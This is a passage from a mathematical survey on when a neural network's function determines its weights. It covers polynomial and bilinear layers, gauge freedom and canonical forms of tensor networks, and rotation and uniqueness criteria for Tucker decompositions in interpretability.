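which also generates Pythagorean triples such as 3, 4, 5. For cubes and higher powers, a polynomial version of Fermat's Last Theorem rules out identities between three powers like this one. Newman and Slater proved a more general result in 1979: if no two of k nonzero polynomials are proportional, their r-th powers are linearly independent whenever r > k(k − 2).

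*Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions and Identifiability of Deep Neural Networks* (Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) studies networks whose activation σ is a polynomial with several terms instead of a single power. Suppose two networks compute the same function, and let p₁, p₂, … be the polynomials that enter the last activation in the first network and q₁, q₂, … those in the second. Each output gives a linear relation between the compositions σ(pⱼ) and σ(qₖ). If the compositions of σ with distinct polynomials are linearly independent, each pⱼ that affects the output must equal some qₖ, and the output weights must match. One can then remove the last layer and repeat the argument.

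The missing step was to prove that a generic σ has this property. Kohn and colleagues proved it with a bound on the degree of σ that depends on the degrees of the polynomials entering it. Applying their result to a deep network therefore requires activations whose degrees increase from layer to layer. They conjectured that the bound needs to depend only on the number of polynomials. *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions with Bounded Input Degree*, a preprint by Chang and Hendi (2026), proves a version of this conjecture that is strong enough for the following theorem.

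Suppose a network has no biases, no layer before the output has more than D units, and the activation function σ is a generic polynomial with σ(0) = 0 and degree at least 10D² − 9D + 4. The network's function then determines its weights, up to the order of the neurons, if and only if no neuron is inactive or redundant. A neuron is inactive if all its incoming or all its outgoing weights are zero, and redundant if another neuron in its layer has the same incoming weights. Neurons can no longer be rescaled without changing the function, because a generic σ has terms of several degrees, which scale differently.

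Here only the activation has to be generic, and the theorem covers every setting of the weights. This makes it useful for trained networks, because an analyst can check them directly for inactive and redundant neurons. The theorem also solves the pruning problem for these activations. The argument with pⱼ and qₖ works for two pruned networks without assuming equal widths, so both must have the same neurons.

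The degrees are far from practical, however. The bound requires an activation of degree 26 for layers of two neurons and more than 2.6 million for layers of 512. Chang and Hendi don't claim that their bound is the best possible, but networks A and B show that squares are not enough even for two neurons. Kohn and colleagues also give explicit activations that work, such as (z + 1)ʳ − 1, but for 512 neurons r must still exceed a million. Networks with biases would need a stronger independence result, with the constant polynomial 1 added to the list.

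### Stacked bilinear layers with residual connections

In a transformer, a residual connection adds each layer's output to that layer's input. With bilinear layers, each step replaces x with x + D((Lx) * (Rx)). None of the positive theorems above covers such a network.

Bilinear neurons multiply two different weighted sums, while the theorems require each neuron to be a function of a single weighted sum. Writing each product as a difference of two squares doesn't help, because the two squares have opposite outgoing weights, which never happens with the generic weights the theorems assume. The theorems about high degrees don't apply either, since a bilinear neuron has degree two.

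Width causes a problem even for squares. If layers with 2,048 neurons are connected through a vector of 512 numbers, the matrix connecting the neurons of one layer to those of the next has rank at most 512. Generic 2,048 by 2,048 matrices have full rank, so a theorem about almost all weights leaves out every network of this kind. The basis of the 512 numbers can also vary, which the next section discusses.

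The negative results do carry over to bilinear layers. A bilinear neuron with l = r = 0 always has zero activation, so its output vector can be anything, with or without a residual connection. A squaring layer is a bilinear layer with L = R, so networks A and B are also two stacks of bilinear layers that compute the same function. The Jacobian criterion also carries over, because it applies to any function that is polynomial in its weights.

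Residual connections also change what the function reveals. Suppose there is one input, the first layer adds ax² and the second adds b times the square of what it receives. The output is

x + (a + b)x² + 2abx³ + a²bx⁴.

The coefficient of x² gives only the sum of the two layers' contributions. But the last coefficient divided by the one before it is a/2, so the function determines both a and b as long as neither is zero.

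With more inputs, this can fail. Let the first layer add t·x₁x₂ to x₃ and the second layer add (1 − t)·x₁x₂ to x₃. Neither layer changes x₁ or x₂, so the third output is x₃ + x₁x₂ for every t. When t is between 0 and 1, both neurons are active and neither is redundant within its layer, yet the weights can vary continuously without changing the function. The criterion for high-degree activations therefore can't hold unchanged for residual networks. A trained transformer may well contain neurons like these, which read quantities that nearby layers don't change and write to directions that those layers don't read. The function then doesn't determine which layer does the computation.

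## Gauge freedom and canonical forms of tensor networks

Inserting an invertible matrix G and its inverse on a bond leaves the function unchanged. For a bond of dimension 512, G has 262,144 entries, all of them free parameters. Interpreting the individual numbers on the bond therefore requires a rule for choosing G. Canonical forms provide such rules, which are simplest for a chain of tensors. Physicists use canonical forms mostly to make computations faster and more stable.

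### Chains of tensors

A tensor with 20 indices of dimension 2 has 1,048,576 entries. A matrix product state replaces such a tensor with a chain of small ones, one for each index. For three indices, the chain is

Tᵢⱼₖ = Σₘ Σₙ Aᵢₘ Bₘⱼₙ Cₙₖ,

where m and n are the bonds. For each value of j, the entries of B form a matrix Bⱼ, so every entry of T is a row of A times a matrix times a column of C. With 20 indices and bonds of dimension 8, the chain has only 2,336 entries. It can't represent every tensor of that size exactly, but a chain with bonds of dimension up to 1,024 can.

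Numerical analysts, who developed the same format independently, call it a tensor train. *Quantum-inspired tensor networks in machine learning models* (Valverde, García Olaizola and colleagues, 2026) reviews its use as a standalone model and as a way to compress the layers of ordinary networks. As a model, a chain can read a sequence of input vectors one at a time. Each site multiplies a hidden vector by a matrix whose entries are linear in the current input, and the bonds carry the hidden vector from site to site.

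Inserting G and its inverse on the first bond replaces A with AG and every Bⱼ with G⁻¹Bⱼ, which leaves T unchanged. Perez-Garcia, Verstraete and colleagues prove in *Matrix Product State Representations* that if two chains with open ends represent the same tensor, such matrices on the bonds relate them, apart from bond dimensions that one of the chains doesn't need. They therefore can't differ as much as networks A and B in the previous section, which computed the same function from unrelated features.

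Valverde and colleagues describe how a model's owner can use this freedom to make private information harder to extract from the parameters. The owner randomises the bases on the bonds, which doesn't affect the predictions. Anyone who interpreted the individual numbers on a bond of such a model would be interpreting the owner's random choices.

### The left-to-right sweep

The first step towards a canonical form is to make the basis on each bond orthonormal. The QR factorisation writes a matrix as a product QR, where Q has orthonormal columns and R is upper triangular. For the three-site chain, the sweep goes as follows:

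1. Factor A as Q₁R₁. Keep Q₁ as the new first tensor and replace every Bⱼ with R₁Bⱼ.
2. Stack the new matrices Bⱼ on top of one another to form one tall matrix, and factor it as Q₂R₂. Cut Q₂ back into slices, which become the new second tensor.
3. Replace C with R₂C.

Each step moves a matrix across a bond without changing the product, so the chain still represents T. A longer chain repeats the second step at every inner site. At the end, every tensor except the last satisfies

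Σⱼ BⱼᵀBⱼ = I,

and physicists call the chain left-canonical. A sweep in the opposite direction gives the right-canonical form.

This form makes many calculations faster. For example, the sum of the squares of all entries of T equals the sum of the squares of the entries of the last tensor, because the orthonormal tensors do not change this sum. According to *Entanglement and tensor network states* (Eisert, 2013), a good choice of gauge is part of the reason a typical physical calculation on n sites with bond dimension D takes on the order of nD³ operations instead of n²D⁴.

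However, the left-canonical form doesn't fix the bases completely. If W is an orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation that may include a reflection, then QW has orthonormal columns whenever Q does. Inserting W and its inverse Wᵀ on any bond therefore keeps the chain left-canonical. Bridgeman and Chubb (2017), in *Hand-waving and Interpretive Dance*, call the left-canonical form a partial gauge fixing. On a bond of dimension 512, it leaves 130,816 of the 262,144 gauge parameters free. This freedom doesn't affect the energies or correlations a physicist wants to compute, but the whole rotation problem remains for anyone looking for features, because any orthonormal basis is still allowed.

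### Removing the rotation

The singular value decomposition can remove the rotation. Starting from the left-canonical chain, we factor the last tensor as C = USVᵀ, where S holds the singular values in decreasing order. Vᵀ, whose rows are orthonormal, becomes the new last tensor. We multiply the orthogonal matrix U into B, the tensor to the left, which replaces the arbitrary basis on the bond with a particular one. To continue to the next bond, we also multiply S into B and decompose the result in the same way.

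At the bond where S sits, everything on the left is orthonormal and so is everything on the right. So if we flatten T into a matrix, with the indices to the left of the bond as rows and those to the right as columns, the chain is exactly the SVD of that matrix. The matrix depends only on T, so the basis is unique and doesn't depend on the chain we started from.

Physicists use several canonical forms. *Tensor network methods for non-perturbative dynamics of open quantum systems* (2026) defines the mixed canonical form as one in which the tensors to the left of a chosen site are left-canonical, those to the right are right-canonical, and the chosen tensor contains the singular values. Vidal's form has a separate diagonal matrix of singular values on every bond, so one can read off the decomposition at any bond directly, as *Efficient numerical simulations with Tensor Networks* (2018) points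 out.

The procedure also removes redundancy. Bridgeman and Chubb give two chains for a tensor whose only nonzero entry is the first one. One chain uses the numbers 1 and 0 at each site, and the other uses the 2 by 2 matrices

```
( 1  0 )     and     ( 0  0 )
( 0  0 )             ( 0  0 )
```

The second hidden dimension contributes nothing, so its singular value is zero on every bond and we can delete it. A spare neuron was enough to destroy uniqueness in the earlier sections, but a spare dimension makes no difference here because every tensor has a canonical form with the smallest possible bonds. Computing this form requires only standard matrix factorisations.

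### What remains when singular values coincide

A two-site chain is simply a product of two matrices. Take

```
A = ( 0.6  -0.2 )     B = (  2.8  0.2 )     M = AB = ( 2  0 )
    ( 0.8   1.4 )         ( -1.6  0.6 )              ( 0  1 )
```

and read it as a small linear network with input x, hidden vector Bx and output Mx. The QR factorisation of A is

```
Q = ( 0.6  -0.8 )     R = ( 1  1 )     RB = (  1.2  0.8 )
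    ( 0.8   0.6 )         ( 0  1 )          ( -1.6  0.6 )
```

The chain with the matrices Q and RB is left-canonical. Its hidden quantities are 1.2x₁ + 0.8x₂ and −1.6x₁ + 0.6x₂, but the rows of RB are not orthogonal. The SVD of RB gives the rotation that makes them orthogonal, with singular values 2 and 1. This rotation turns the first matrix into the identity and the hidden quantities into 2x₁ and x₂.

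Only the signs are still free, and they rarely matter in an explanation. We can replace x₂ with −x₂ if we also flip the sign of the second column of the first matrix, and likewise for 2x₁, which gives four versions.

Now keep A and change B so that M is the identity matrix, whose singular values are 1 and 1:

```
B = (  1.4  0.2 )     RB = (  0.6  0.8 )
    ( -0.8  0.6 )          ( -0.8  0.6 )
```

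The QR step gives the same Q as before. This time the rows of RB are already orthogonal and have length 1, so the hidden quantities 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ and −0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂ meet every condition of the canonical form. However, x₁ and x₂ also meet them, as does every other rotation of the pair. The result therefore depends on the choice of A, which should have been irrelevant.

In general, each singular value that occurs once leaves a sign undetermined, and each one that occurs m times leaves an orthogonal transformation of an m-dimensional space undetermined. The space itself is still unique, so an analyst could report it as a unit, much like a block term whose internal basis the function doesn't determine.

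Exactly equal singular values are rare in random matrices, but symmetry can produce them. For example, a residual connection by itself is an identity matrix, so all its singular values equal 1. Nearly equal singular values are a more common problem because they make the singular vectors highly sensitive to small changes in the weights, as a later section explains.

### Trees and stacked layers

The same method works for trees, which are tensor networks without closed loops. One chooses a central tensor and works inwards from the leaves, making each tensor orthonormal towards the centre and passing the remaining matrix to the next tensor. *Tensor network methods with graph enhancement* (2011) describes this sweep. Singular value decompositions then fix the rotation on each bond. *The Tensor Networks Anthology* (2017) shows that the result simultaneously contains the SVD for every cut of the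 tree at a single bond, and that no bond can be made smaller without changing the tensor.

Stacked bilinear layers form a tree of this kind. In a two-layer stack, the second layer's tensor has two input bonds, each connected to a copy of the first layer's tensor. A third layer would have two copies of this tree below it, so the number of leaves doubles with each layer. Because the copies of a layer are identical, one QR factorisation per layer is enough. If one first symmetrises every layer's tensor in its two inputs, the two bonds also have the same singular vectors, and the copies remain identical throughout. The ODT algorithm, discussed in a later section, applies canonical forms to stacked bilinear layers.

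Residual connections fit into the same tree. If we append a constant 1 to x, the sum x + D((Lx) * (Rx)) is bilinear in two copies of the input, because x can be written as x times 1. The canonical basis may then mix the constant with other quantities on the bond.

However, the canonical form is unique only for a given tensor of the whole tree, and the function of a stack doesn't fully determine that tensor. Networks A and B have different tree tensors, which become equal only after averaging over the order of all four inputs. Their canonical forms therefore differ, and no change of basis turns the quantities on one network's bond into those on the other's. A canonical form removes the arbitrary choice of basis on the bond, but not the ambiguity between A and B.

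### Why loops are harder

The argument for chains and trees works because cutting a bond splits the network in two. This gives a matrix with one part's indices as rows and the other's as columns, and its SVD determines the basis. If we join the ends of a chain to make a ring, cutting one bond leaves the network in one piece, so there is no such matrix. The QR sweep also fails, because after a full turn the leftover matrix R has to be absorbed into the first tensor, which spoils that tensor's orthonormality.

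*On Stability of Tensor Networks and Canonical Forms* (2020) states that, ideally, the tensors surrounding a chosen tensor in any network should together form a map that preserves lengths. Valverde and colleagues note that an exact centre of this kind doesn't exist in general for networks with loops. *Gauge fixing, canonical forms and optimal truncations in tensor networks* (Evenbly, 2018) nevertheless proposes a canonical form for arbitrary networks and a measure of the correlations around closed loops. *Gauging tensor networks with belief propagation* (2023) extends Vidal's form to networks with loops, but acknowledges that such local gauge choices lack some of the benefits that canonical forms have on trees.

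Physicists care most about two-dimensional grids. *Matrix Product States and Projected Entangled Pair States* (2020) reports theorems that bond matrices are the only freedom for certain classes of grids, but explains that a theorem as general as the one for chains is out of reach. For example, no algorithm can decide, for every tensor, whether copies of it on a periodic grid contract to zero for all grid sizes. This result concerns infinitely many grid sizes, so it doesn't apply directly to a trained network, which has a fixed size.

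The minimal canonical form avoids the need to cut the network. Acuaviva, Makam and colleagues (2022), in *The minimal canonical form of a tensor network*, introduced it for networks that repeat one tensor, on a ring or on a grid of any dimension. Among all the versions of the tensor that one can reach by changing bases on the bonds, it picks the one whose entries have the smallest sum of squares. They prove that this version always exists, if one allows limits, and that it is unique up to a rotation on each bond. On a ring of matrices Bⱼ, the minimum occurs exactly when

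Σⱼ BⱼBⱼᵀ = Σⱼ BⱼᵀBⱼ,

so the two sides of each bond are balanced.

A small example shows why limits are necessary. Let each site of a ring multiply by the matrix

```
( 1  x )
( 0  1 )
```

where x is the input at that site, and let the output be the trace of the product of all the matrices. Rescaling the first basis vector on every bond turns x into tx for any nonzero t that we like. The entries of the tensor get smaller as t shrinks, but t can't be zero, so the smallest version is a limit in which the term with x has vanished. Nothing is lost, because the trace is 2 whatever the inputs are.

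With the same matrices, reading out the top right entry of the product instead gives the sum of all the inputs. *Uniform matrix product states with a boundary* (Florido-Llinàs, Alhambra and colleagues, 2025) studies chains of this kind, where an extra matrix at the boundary selects what to read out. The established canonical form for rings discards entries above the diagonal blocks, which would delete the sum here, so the paper develops a more general canonical form that keeps them. This case is relevant to any model that applies the same weights at every step and accumulates information.

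For someone looking for features, the minimal canonical form has the same limitation as the left-canonical form, since it leaves a rotation on each bond undetermined. On a ring, one could fix the rotation by diagonalising the balanced matrix Σⱼ BⱼBⱼᵀ, but this would again fail where eigenvalues coincide. The minimal canonical form also takes more computation. Acuaviva and colleagues give two algorithms for it. The first reaches high accuracy quickly, but its running time on grids grows exponentially with the bond dimension. The second scales well with the bond dimension but slows down as the required accuracy increases. *Complexity theory of orbit closure intersection for tensors* (2024) proves that deciding whether two grid tensors are equivalent in this sense is at least as hard as deciding whether two graphs are the same up to relabelling, a problem with no known polynomial-time algorithm.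 *Truncating loopy tensor networks by zero-mode gauge fixing* (2026) still lists the lack of a tractable canonical form among the weaknesses of grids.

Fixing the gauge can matter a great deal in practice. Tang, Vanderstraeten and Haegeman (2025), in *Gauging the variational optimization of projected entangled-pair states*, used gradient descent to look for the lowest-energy state of interacting particles on an infinite grid. The exact energy doesn't depend on the gauge, but energies on such a grid can only be computed approximately, and the approximation error does depend on the gauge. Without gauge fixing, the computed energy kept falling with no apparent limit, and the computed particle density drifted away from its exact value of 1. When Tang and colleagues put the resulting tensors into the minimal canonical form and measured again, the energies were high. The optimiser had been lowering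 the computed energy by moving along the gauge directions, which increased the error. With the gauge fixed, the same approximation converged quickly.

They tested a single model with only one gauge parameter left, and the problem shrank as they made the approximation more accurate. Still, an interpretability method that optimises an approximate score over different ways of writing the same network could fail similarly.

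### The choice of inner product

The QR factorisation and the SVD both require an inner product, which determines the lengths of vectors and which vectors are orthogonal. The canonical form does not depend on the choice of basis on internal bonds, but it can change completely with the basis of the inputs or outputs.

The two worked examples above differ only in the units of the first input. In the first example, the outputs were 2x₁ and x₂, and the singular values 2 and 1 gave a unique basis. If we measure the first input in units half as large, its value becomes x₁′ = 2x₁. The outputs are then x₁′ and x₂, and the matrix is the identity. The canonical form now allows every rotation of x₁′ and x₂, so it no longer gives unique features, even though the network computes the same function as before.

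A suitable choice of input coordinates can also turn any set of orthogonal output directions into the canonical ones. Let the network's matrix M be invertible, let U be an orthogonal matrix whose columns are the chosen directions, and let S be a diagonal matrix with distinct positive entries. If we define new input coordinates x′ by Mx = USx′, the network's matrix becomes US, and its singular vectors on the output side are the columns of U.

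Rank-one terms behave differently. If x = Gx′ for an invertible matrix G, a neuron d(l·x)(r·x) becomes

d((Gᵀl)·x′)((Gᵀr)·x′).

The weight vectors have changed, but the neuron has the same value on every input. For example, in the units above, x₁x₂ becomes ½x₁′x₂, which is the same product. Uniqueness also carries over, because any alternative decomposition in the new coordinates would give an alternative in the old ones. The k-ranks in Kruskal's theorem are unchanged too, because an invertible matrix preserves linear independence. Two analysts who use different input coordinates will therefore find the same terms if the CP decomposition is unique. With a canonical form, they are sure to agree only if their coordinates differ by a rotation.

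The same holds on the bonds between layers, where a change of basis alters the weight vectors but not what each neuron computes. If every layer's terms are unique, one can identify the neurons without fixing the gauge.

This advantage applies to exact decompositions. An analyst who keeps only the most important terms must choose an error measure, and the usual sum of squared differences depends on an inner product for CP decompositions too.

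In quantum physics, the inner product determines the probabilities of measurement outcomes, so a physicist who rescaled one basis state would predict different experimental results. The squared singular values at a bond of a normalised state are also probabilities. Perez-Garcia and colleagues identify them with the nonzero eigenvalues of the operator that describes one part of the system by itself. The inputs of a neural network have no built-in inner product, so treating all pixels, or all coordinates of a word's vector, as orthogonal directions of equal length is a convention.

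One way to choose is to use the data. As Bridgeman and Chubb explain, truncating the SVD gives the best low-rank approximation when every entry of the matrix counts equally. But some entries may matter less because they multiply inputs that are almost always zero. For a linear layer, one can first change to coordinates in which the inputs are uncorrelated and have the same average square, so that truncation minimises the average squared error of the outputs on the data. The canonical features would then depend on the data as well as the weights, so they could differ between datasets. For a bilinear layer, this change of coordinates alone is not enough, because the average squared error involves products of four inputs.

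## Rotating a Tucker decomposition towards a simple core

In a Tucker decomposition of a tensor with three indices, a bond connects each of the three factor matrices to the small core, and the basis on each bond is arbitrary. The canonical forms of the previous section choose these bases by orthogonality. Psychologists, who introduced the decomposition in the 1960s, also developed methods for choosing the bases that make it easiest to read, which usually means getting as many entries as possible near zero.

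### What the tensor determines

We can replace a factor matrix U with UR, for any invertible R, if we also multiply the core by R⁻¹ along the corresponding mode (see the first section). Kiers (1997), in *Three-Mode Orthomax Rotation*, credits Tucker with describing this freedom in 1966. Each factor can have its own R, so for a 10 by 10 by 10 core the three R matrices have 300 free entries in total.

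U and UR have the same column space. If the core is as small as possible, this is also the column space of the matrix formed by flattening the tensor T with U's index as rows, so it depends only on T. Unconstrained Tucker decompositions therefore estimate only a subspace for each index, as Zhou, Cichocki and colleagues (2014) note in *Efficient Nonnegative Tucker Decompositions*. For a bilinear layer, these subspaces show which input directions the layer depends on and which output directions it can produce, but not how to divide either space into features.

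### The higher-order singular value decomposition

The most common way to choose the bases extends the SVD. For each index, one flattens T into a matrix whose rows correspond to that index and takes the left singular vectors as the factor matrix. Multiplying T by the transposes of the three factor matrices then gives the core. *A Multilinear Singular Value Decomposition* (De Lathauwer, De Moor and Vandewalle, 2000) analyses the uniqueness of this decomposition and its close analogy with the matrix SVD.

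The resulting core is all-orthogonal, meaning that for any two different slices along the same index, the products of matching entries sum to zero. The size of each slice (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is a singular value of the corresponding flattening, and the slices are ordered from largest to smallest. The bases are unique up to signs if the singular values for each index are distinct. As with canonical forms on bonds, the result depends on the inner product, and basis vectors with equal singular values can be rotated among themselves.

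Qian, Aurora and colleagues (2025) used this rule in *Smooth tensor decomposition with application to ambulatory blood pressure monitoring data* to interpret hourly measurements from 207 patients. Their tensor had indices for the hour, the type of measurement (two blood pressures and heart rate) and the patient, and they left the patient index uncompressed. The three time components they kept corresponded to the overall level, the size of the night-time dip and its timing. Patients with higher scores on the timing component tended to go to sleep earlier, according to separate activity monitors. An orthogonal basis can thus be meaningful, although these components also depended on standardising the three measurements first.

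All-orthogonality doesn't make the core sparse. For a 10 by 10 by 10 core, it imposes only 135 equations on 1,000 entries, so most all-orthogonal cores have no zeros. Every component for one index then interacts with every pair of components for the other two.

### Measuring simplicity

Factor analysts had already faced this problem with matrices. Rotating a row preserves the sum of its squared entries but can change the sum of their fourth powers, which is larger when a few entries account for most of the sum of squares. For example, the vector (1, 0) has a fourth-power sum of 1, while (0.71, 0.71), which has the same length, has a sum of 0.5.

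The orthomax criteria build on this idea. For a matrix with m rows and entries λᵢₗ, one chooses the rotation that maximises

Σₗ [ Σᵢ λᵢₗ⁴ − (γ/m)(Σᵢ λᵢₗ²)² ].

With γ = 0, this is quartimax, the sum of all fourth powers. With γ = 1, it is varimax, which is proportional to the sum over columns of the variance of each column's squared entries. Quartimax tends to produce a general factor, a column with large entries in every row. Varimax discourages this, because a column of equal entries has no variance.

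The two criteria can give different answers for the same matrix:

```
( 3   1 )     and     ( 1.41  2.83 )
( 3  -1 )             ( 2.83  1.41 )
```

The second matrix is the first one rotated by 45 degrees. The fourth powers of their entries sum to 164 and 136, so the first scores higher on quartimax. The squared entries in each column of the first matrix are equal, so its varimax score is zero, the lowest possible, and the second scores higher. If the rows are two tests, the quartimax solution has one general ability and a small contrast, while the varimax solution has two abilities that contribute to the tests in different proportions.

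### Simplifying the core

To apply these criteria to a core, Kiers arranges its entries as a matrix in three ways, each with the slices along one index as columns, and maximises a weighted sum of the three orthomax scores. The algorithm finds the best rotation for one index while holding the other two fixed, then moves to the next index, and repeats until the score stops rising. When γ = 0 for all three matrices, the score is proportional to the sum of the fourth powers of all core entries.

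Take a 2 by 2 by 2 core C whose only nonzero entries are C₁₁₁ = 3 and C₂₂₂ = 1. With identity matrices as factors, it describes a layer that computes y₁ = 3x₁² and y₂ = x₂². Rotating all three bases by 45 degrees gives a core with the slices

```
C₁ = ( 0.71  1.41 )     C₂ = ( 1.41  0.71 )
     ( 1.41  0.71 )          ( 0.71  1.41 )
```

The function hasn't changed, but every output component now depends on every product of input components. The sum of the squares is still 10, while the sum of the fourth powers has fallen from 82 to 17.

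From this dense core, the best rotation for the first index raises the sum to 20.5, the best for the second raises it to 41, and the best for the third returns it to 82. The core is then diagonal again, up to order and signs. The fourth powers of a matrix's entries never add up to more than the fourth powers of its singular values. Applying this to each slice shows that the sum can't exceed 82 for any choice of orthonormal bases, and that only the diagonal core reaches this limit.

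The higher-order SVD would also recover this core, because the singular values for each index, 3 and 1, are different. If we change both nonzero entries to 1, the singular values are equal and every rotation of the three bases gives an all-orthogonal core. The simplicity criterion still distinguishes these cores, giving the diagonal one a score of 2 and the version rotated by 45 degrees, which has four entries of 0.71, a score of 1.

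But an algorithm that starts from the rotated version will stay there, because any small rotation lowers the score, even one that moves all three bases together. Kiers warns about such local maxima and runs his algorithm from six starting points, five of them random.

Earlier methods rotated the core towards a fixed pattern. Cohen, MacCallum and Kroonenberg made the slices of the core as diagonal as possible, and in 1992 Kiers proposed concentrating the core on the entries C₁₁₁, C₂₂₂ and so on. An exactly diagonal core gives a sum of rank-one terms, to which Kruskal's theorem applies. However, most cores can't be made diagonal. A 10 by 10 by 10 core has 990 off-diagonal entries to set to zero, but orthogonal rotations of its three bases have only 135 free parameters.

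Orthogonal rotations also can't diagonalise the core of the two-neuron layer from the first section, because its input vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) aren't orthogonal. Kruskal proposed a fourth-power criterion in 1988 that allows oblique rotations, which don't have to keep the basis vectors orthogonal. Kiers preferred orthogonal rotations partly because they are simpler to compute and partly because they allow the model's fit to be divided neatly among the components.

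### Simple core or simple factors

Making the core simple can make the factor matrices complicated. Suppose the dense core above is the whole tensor, with identity matrices as factors. The core has eight nonzero entries and the factors have six. If we rotate the factors to make the core diagonal, the core has only two nonzero entries, but all twelve factor entries are nonzero. Both versions have 14 nonzero entries in total, so we can't use that count to decide which is simpler.

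*Joint Orthomax Rotation of the Core and Component Matrices* (Kiers, 1998) therefore maximizes a criterion that combines the simplicity of the core with that of the factor matrices, and the analyst chooses the weight on the factor matrices. The right weight depends on whether the input coordinates are meaningful. If the inputs are pixels, a factor column with few nonzero entries describes a small set of pixels, which may be easier to interpret. If the input is an internal vector in an arbitrary basis, zeros in the factors mean little, but zeros in the core still show which components interact.

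### Uniqueness from nonnegative factors

Extra structure can make a Tucker decomposition provably unique. *Identifiability of Nonnegative Tucker Decompositions* (Saha, Barbarino and Gillis, 2025) studies decompositions whose factor matrices have no negative entries, while the core can have entries of either sign.

Nonnegativity alone is not enough. For example,

```
U = ( 1  0 )     R = ( 1  1 )     UR = ( 1  1 )
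    ( 0  1 )         ( 0  1 )          ( 0  1 )
    ( 1  1 )                           ( 1  2 )
```

Both U and UR are nonnegative, and the core can absorb R⁻¹. But only U is separable, meaning that for each column, some row has its only nonzero entry in that column. UR has no such row for its first column. In a model of communities, separability means that each community has at least one member who belongs to no other community.

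Saha and colleagues cite Agterberg and Zhang's theorem that if all three factors are separable and the tensor's flattenings have the expected ranks, no other decomposition has separable factors, apart from reordering and rescaling. Since the subspaces are fixed, any alternative to a factor U has the form UR, with R invertible. Multiplying by R turns the special rows of U into multiples of the rows of R, so R can't have negative entries. Exchanging the roles of U and UR shows that R⁻¹ can't have any either. A matrix can only have this property if it reorders and rescales the columns of U.

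Separability is a strong condition, and Saha and colleagues mostly use a weaker one, the sufficiently scattered condition. It requires the rows of a factor to be spread widely enough that their nonnegative combinations include a round cone touching every face of the region of nonnegative vectors. Neither condition guarantees uniqueness among all nonnegative decompositions, so they add a criterion, which in the matrix case is to minimize the absolute value of the core's determinant.

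Suppose a matrix factors as U₁GU₂ᵀ, where each column of U₁ and U₂ sums to 1. An alternative factorization of this form, with factors U₁A and U₂B, has a core with determinant det G / (det A · det B). If U₁ and U₂ are sufficiently scattered, det A and det B are at most 1 in absolute value, and both reach 1 only if A and B just reorder the columns. Any other alternative therefore has a core whose determinant is larger in absolute value.

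For tensors with three indices, Saha and colleagues reduce the problem to such matrices. One of their theorems covers r by r by s cores with s no larger than r. It requires all three factors to be sufficiently scattered, one slice of the tensor along the third index to have rank r, and one along the second index to have rank s. The theorems assume exact decompositions, and the researchers leave noise to later work. The results are also of little use for an ordinary trained layer, since its weights usually have both signs.

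### Uniqueness from sparsity

*When are Overcomplete Topic Models Identifiable?* (Anandkumar, Hsu and colleagues, 2013) shows that sparsity can make a Tucker decomposition unique even with more components than dimensions. In a topic model, each topic is a list of word probabilities, and a document mixes several topics. The frequencies of word sequences form a tensor. In its Tucker decomposition, the columns of the factor matrices are the topics, and the core describes how topics occur together. The model is overcomplete if it has more topics than words in the vocabulary.

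If each word can come from a different topic, the core is dense and the topics of an overcomplete model are not identifiable. Anandkumar and colleagues therefore assume that topics persist for n words at a time. With n = 2, both words of a pair come from the same topic, so every core entry that would assign them to different topics is zero. At the other extreme, a whole document has only one topic, so the core is diagonal and the decomposition is a CP decomposition.

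The topics must also be sparse. Each topic needs its own group of n words from the words it uses, and the topic matrix needs a sufficiently large k-rank. Mixing topics with different vocabularies usually produces a vector with more nonzero entries, so the true topics are the sparsest vectors of the right form. For topics that use random sets of words, Anandkumar and colleagues prove that a vocabulary of p words can support on the order of pⁿ topics if each topic uses between about log p and about p¹ᐟⁿ words. With 10,000 words and n = 2, this allows up to about 100 million topics of at most about 100 words each, ignoring constant factors. The frequencies of four-word sequences are enough to identify them.

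Sparsity and nonnegativity constraints generally help make a decomposition unique, whereas linear dependencies among the columns of a factor leave it only partly unique (Favier and de Almeida, 2014, *Overview of Constrained PARAFAC Models*).

### Does the criterion choose the answer?

The main objection to rotating for simplicity is that the result reflects the analyst's preferences. Quartimax and varimax gave different factors for the matrix above, and no measurement could show that either was wrong. Kiers acknowledges that each choice of weights and parameters seems to lead to a different model, although he reduces the choice to three parameters. The uniqueness theorems don't avoid this problem entirely, because Saha and colleagues define uniqueness relative to an objective and a set of allowed decompositions.

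One can reply that sparsity is a hypothesis about the tensor that may be false. Some rotation always optimizes the criterion, but the resulting core may not be sparse. To test the hypothesis, we need to know how many zeros rotation can produce in any core. Suppose we rotate the bases of a 2 by 2 by 2 core until C₁₁₁ is as large as possible. Then C₂₁₁ must be zero, because otherwise a small rotation of the first basis would make C₁₁₁ larger. The same argument applies to C₁₂₁ and C₁₁₂. Rotation can therefore give any core of this size three zeros, while the diagonal core in the example has six.

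Repeating the procedure on the remaining basis vectors of a 10 by 10 by 10 core gives 135 zeros. Finding about that many in a layer's rotated core is therefore no evidence of structure, but 900 zeros among the 1,000 entries would be a property that almost all cores lack. Since trained cores have small entries instead of exact zeros, a practical test would compare the layer's score with those of random cores after the same kind of rotation. Oblique rotations can produce more zeros, so they need a separate comparison.

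This also helps explain why quartimax and varimax disagree. Like almost any 2 by 2 matrix, the one in that example can have only one zero after rotation, so it has no sparse version. The core with entries 3 and 1 does have a sparse version, and a varimax criterion with equal weights for the three indices also selects the diagonal form. When several criteria agree, that is therefore some evidence that the tensor determines the answer.

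A simulation by Zhou and colleagues shows that recovery can depend strongly on sparsity. They built nonnegative tensors from known factors and cores, set a chosen share of the entries to zero, and added noise as strong as the signal. When more than about 30% of the entries were zero, their algorithms generally recovered the factors with an average error of less than a tenth of a factor's length. With fewer zeros, recovery failed. Zhou and colleagues interpret the successes as evidence of uniqueness, but the failures aren't evidence that other decompositions were equally good, because the fit to the data was worse in those cases. They suspect the algorithms got stuck in local optima.

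The reply is only a partial answer to the objection. A test can show that a layer has an unusually sparse core in some basis, and comparing the best rotations can show whether another basis is nearly as good. But dense and sparse versions of the core give the same outputs, so preferring the sparse one still requires assuming that networks build their computations from components with few interactions. Sparse autoencoders depend on a similar assumption about activations.

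## How far small changes in the weights move the terms

A small change to a layer's weights moves its terms only slightly, because the weights are the vectors in those terms. But two layers whose tensors differ only in the sixth decimal place can have very different neurons. A uniqueness theorem doesn't prevent this, because it only rules out a second set of terms for exactly the same tensor. Noisy training could then end at either set of neurons, since the two layers compute nearly the same function.

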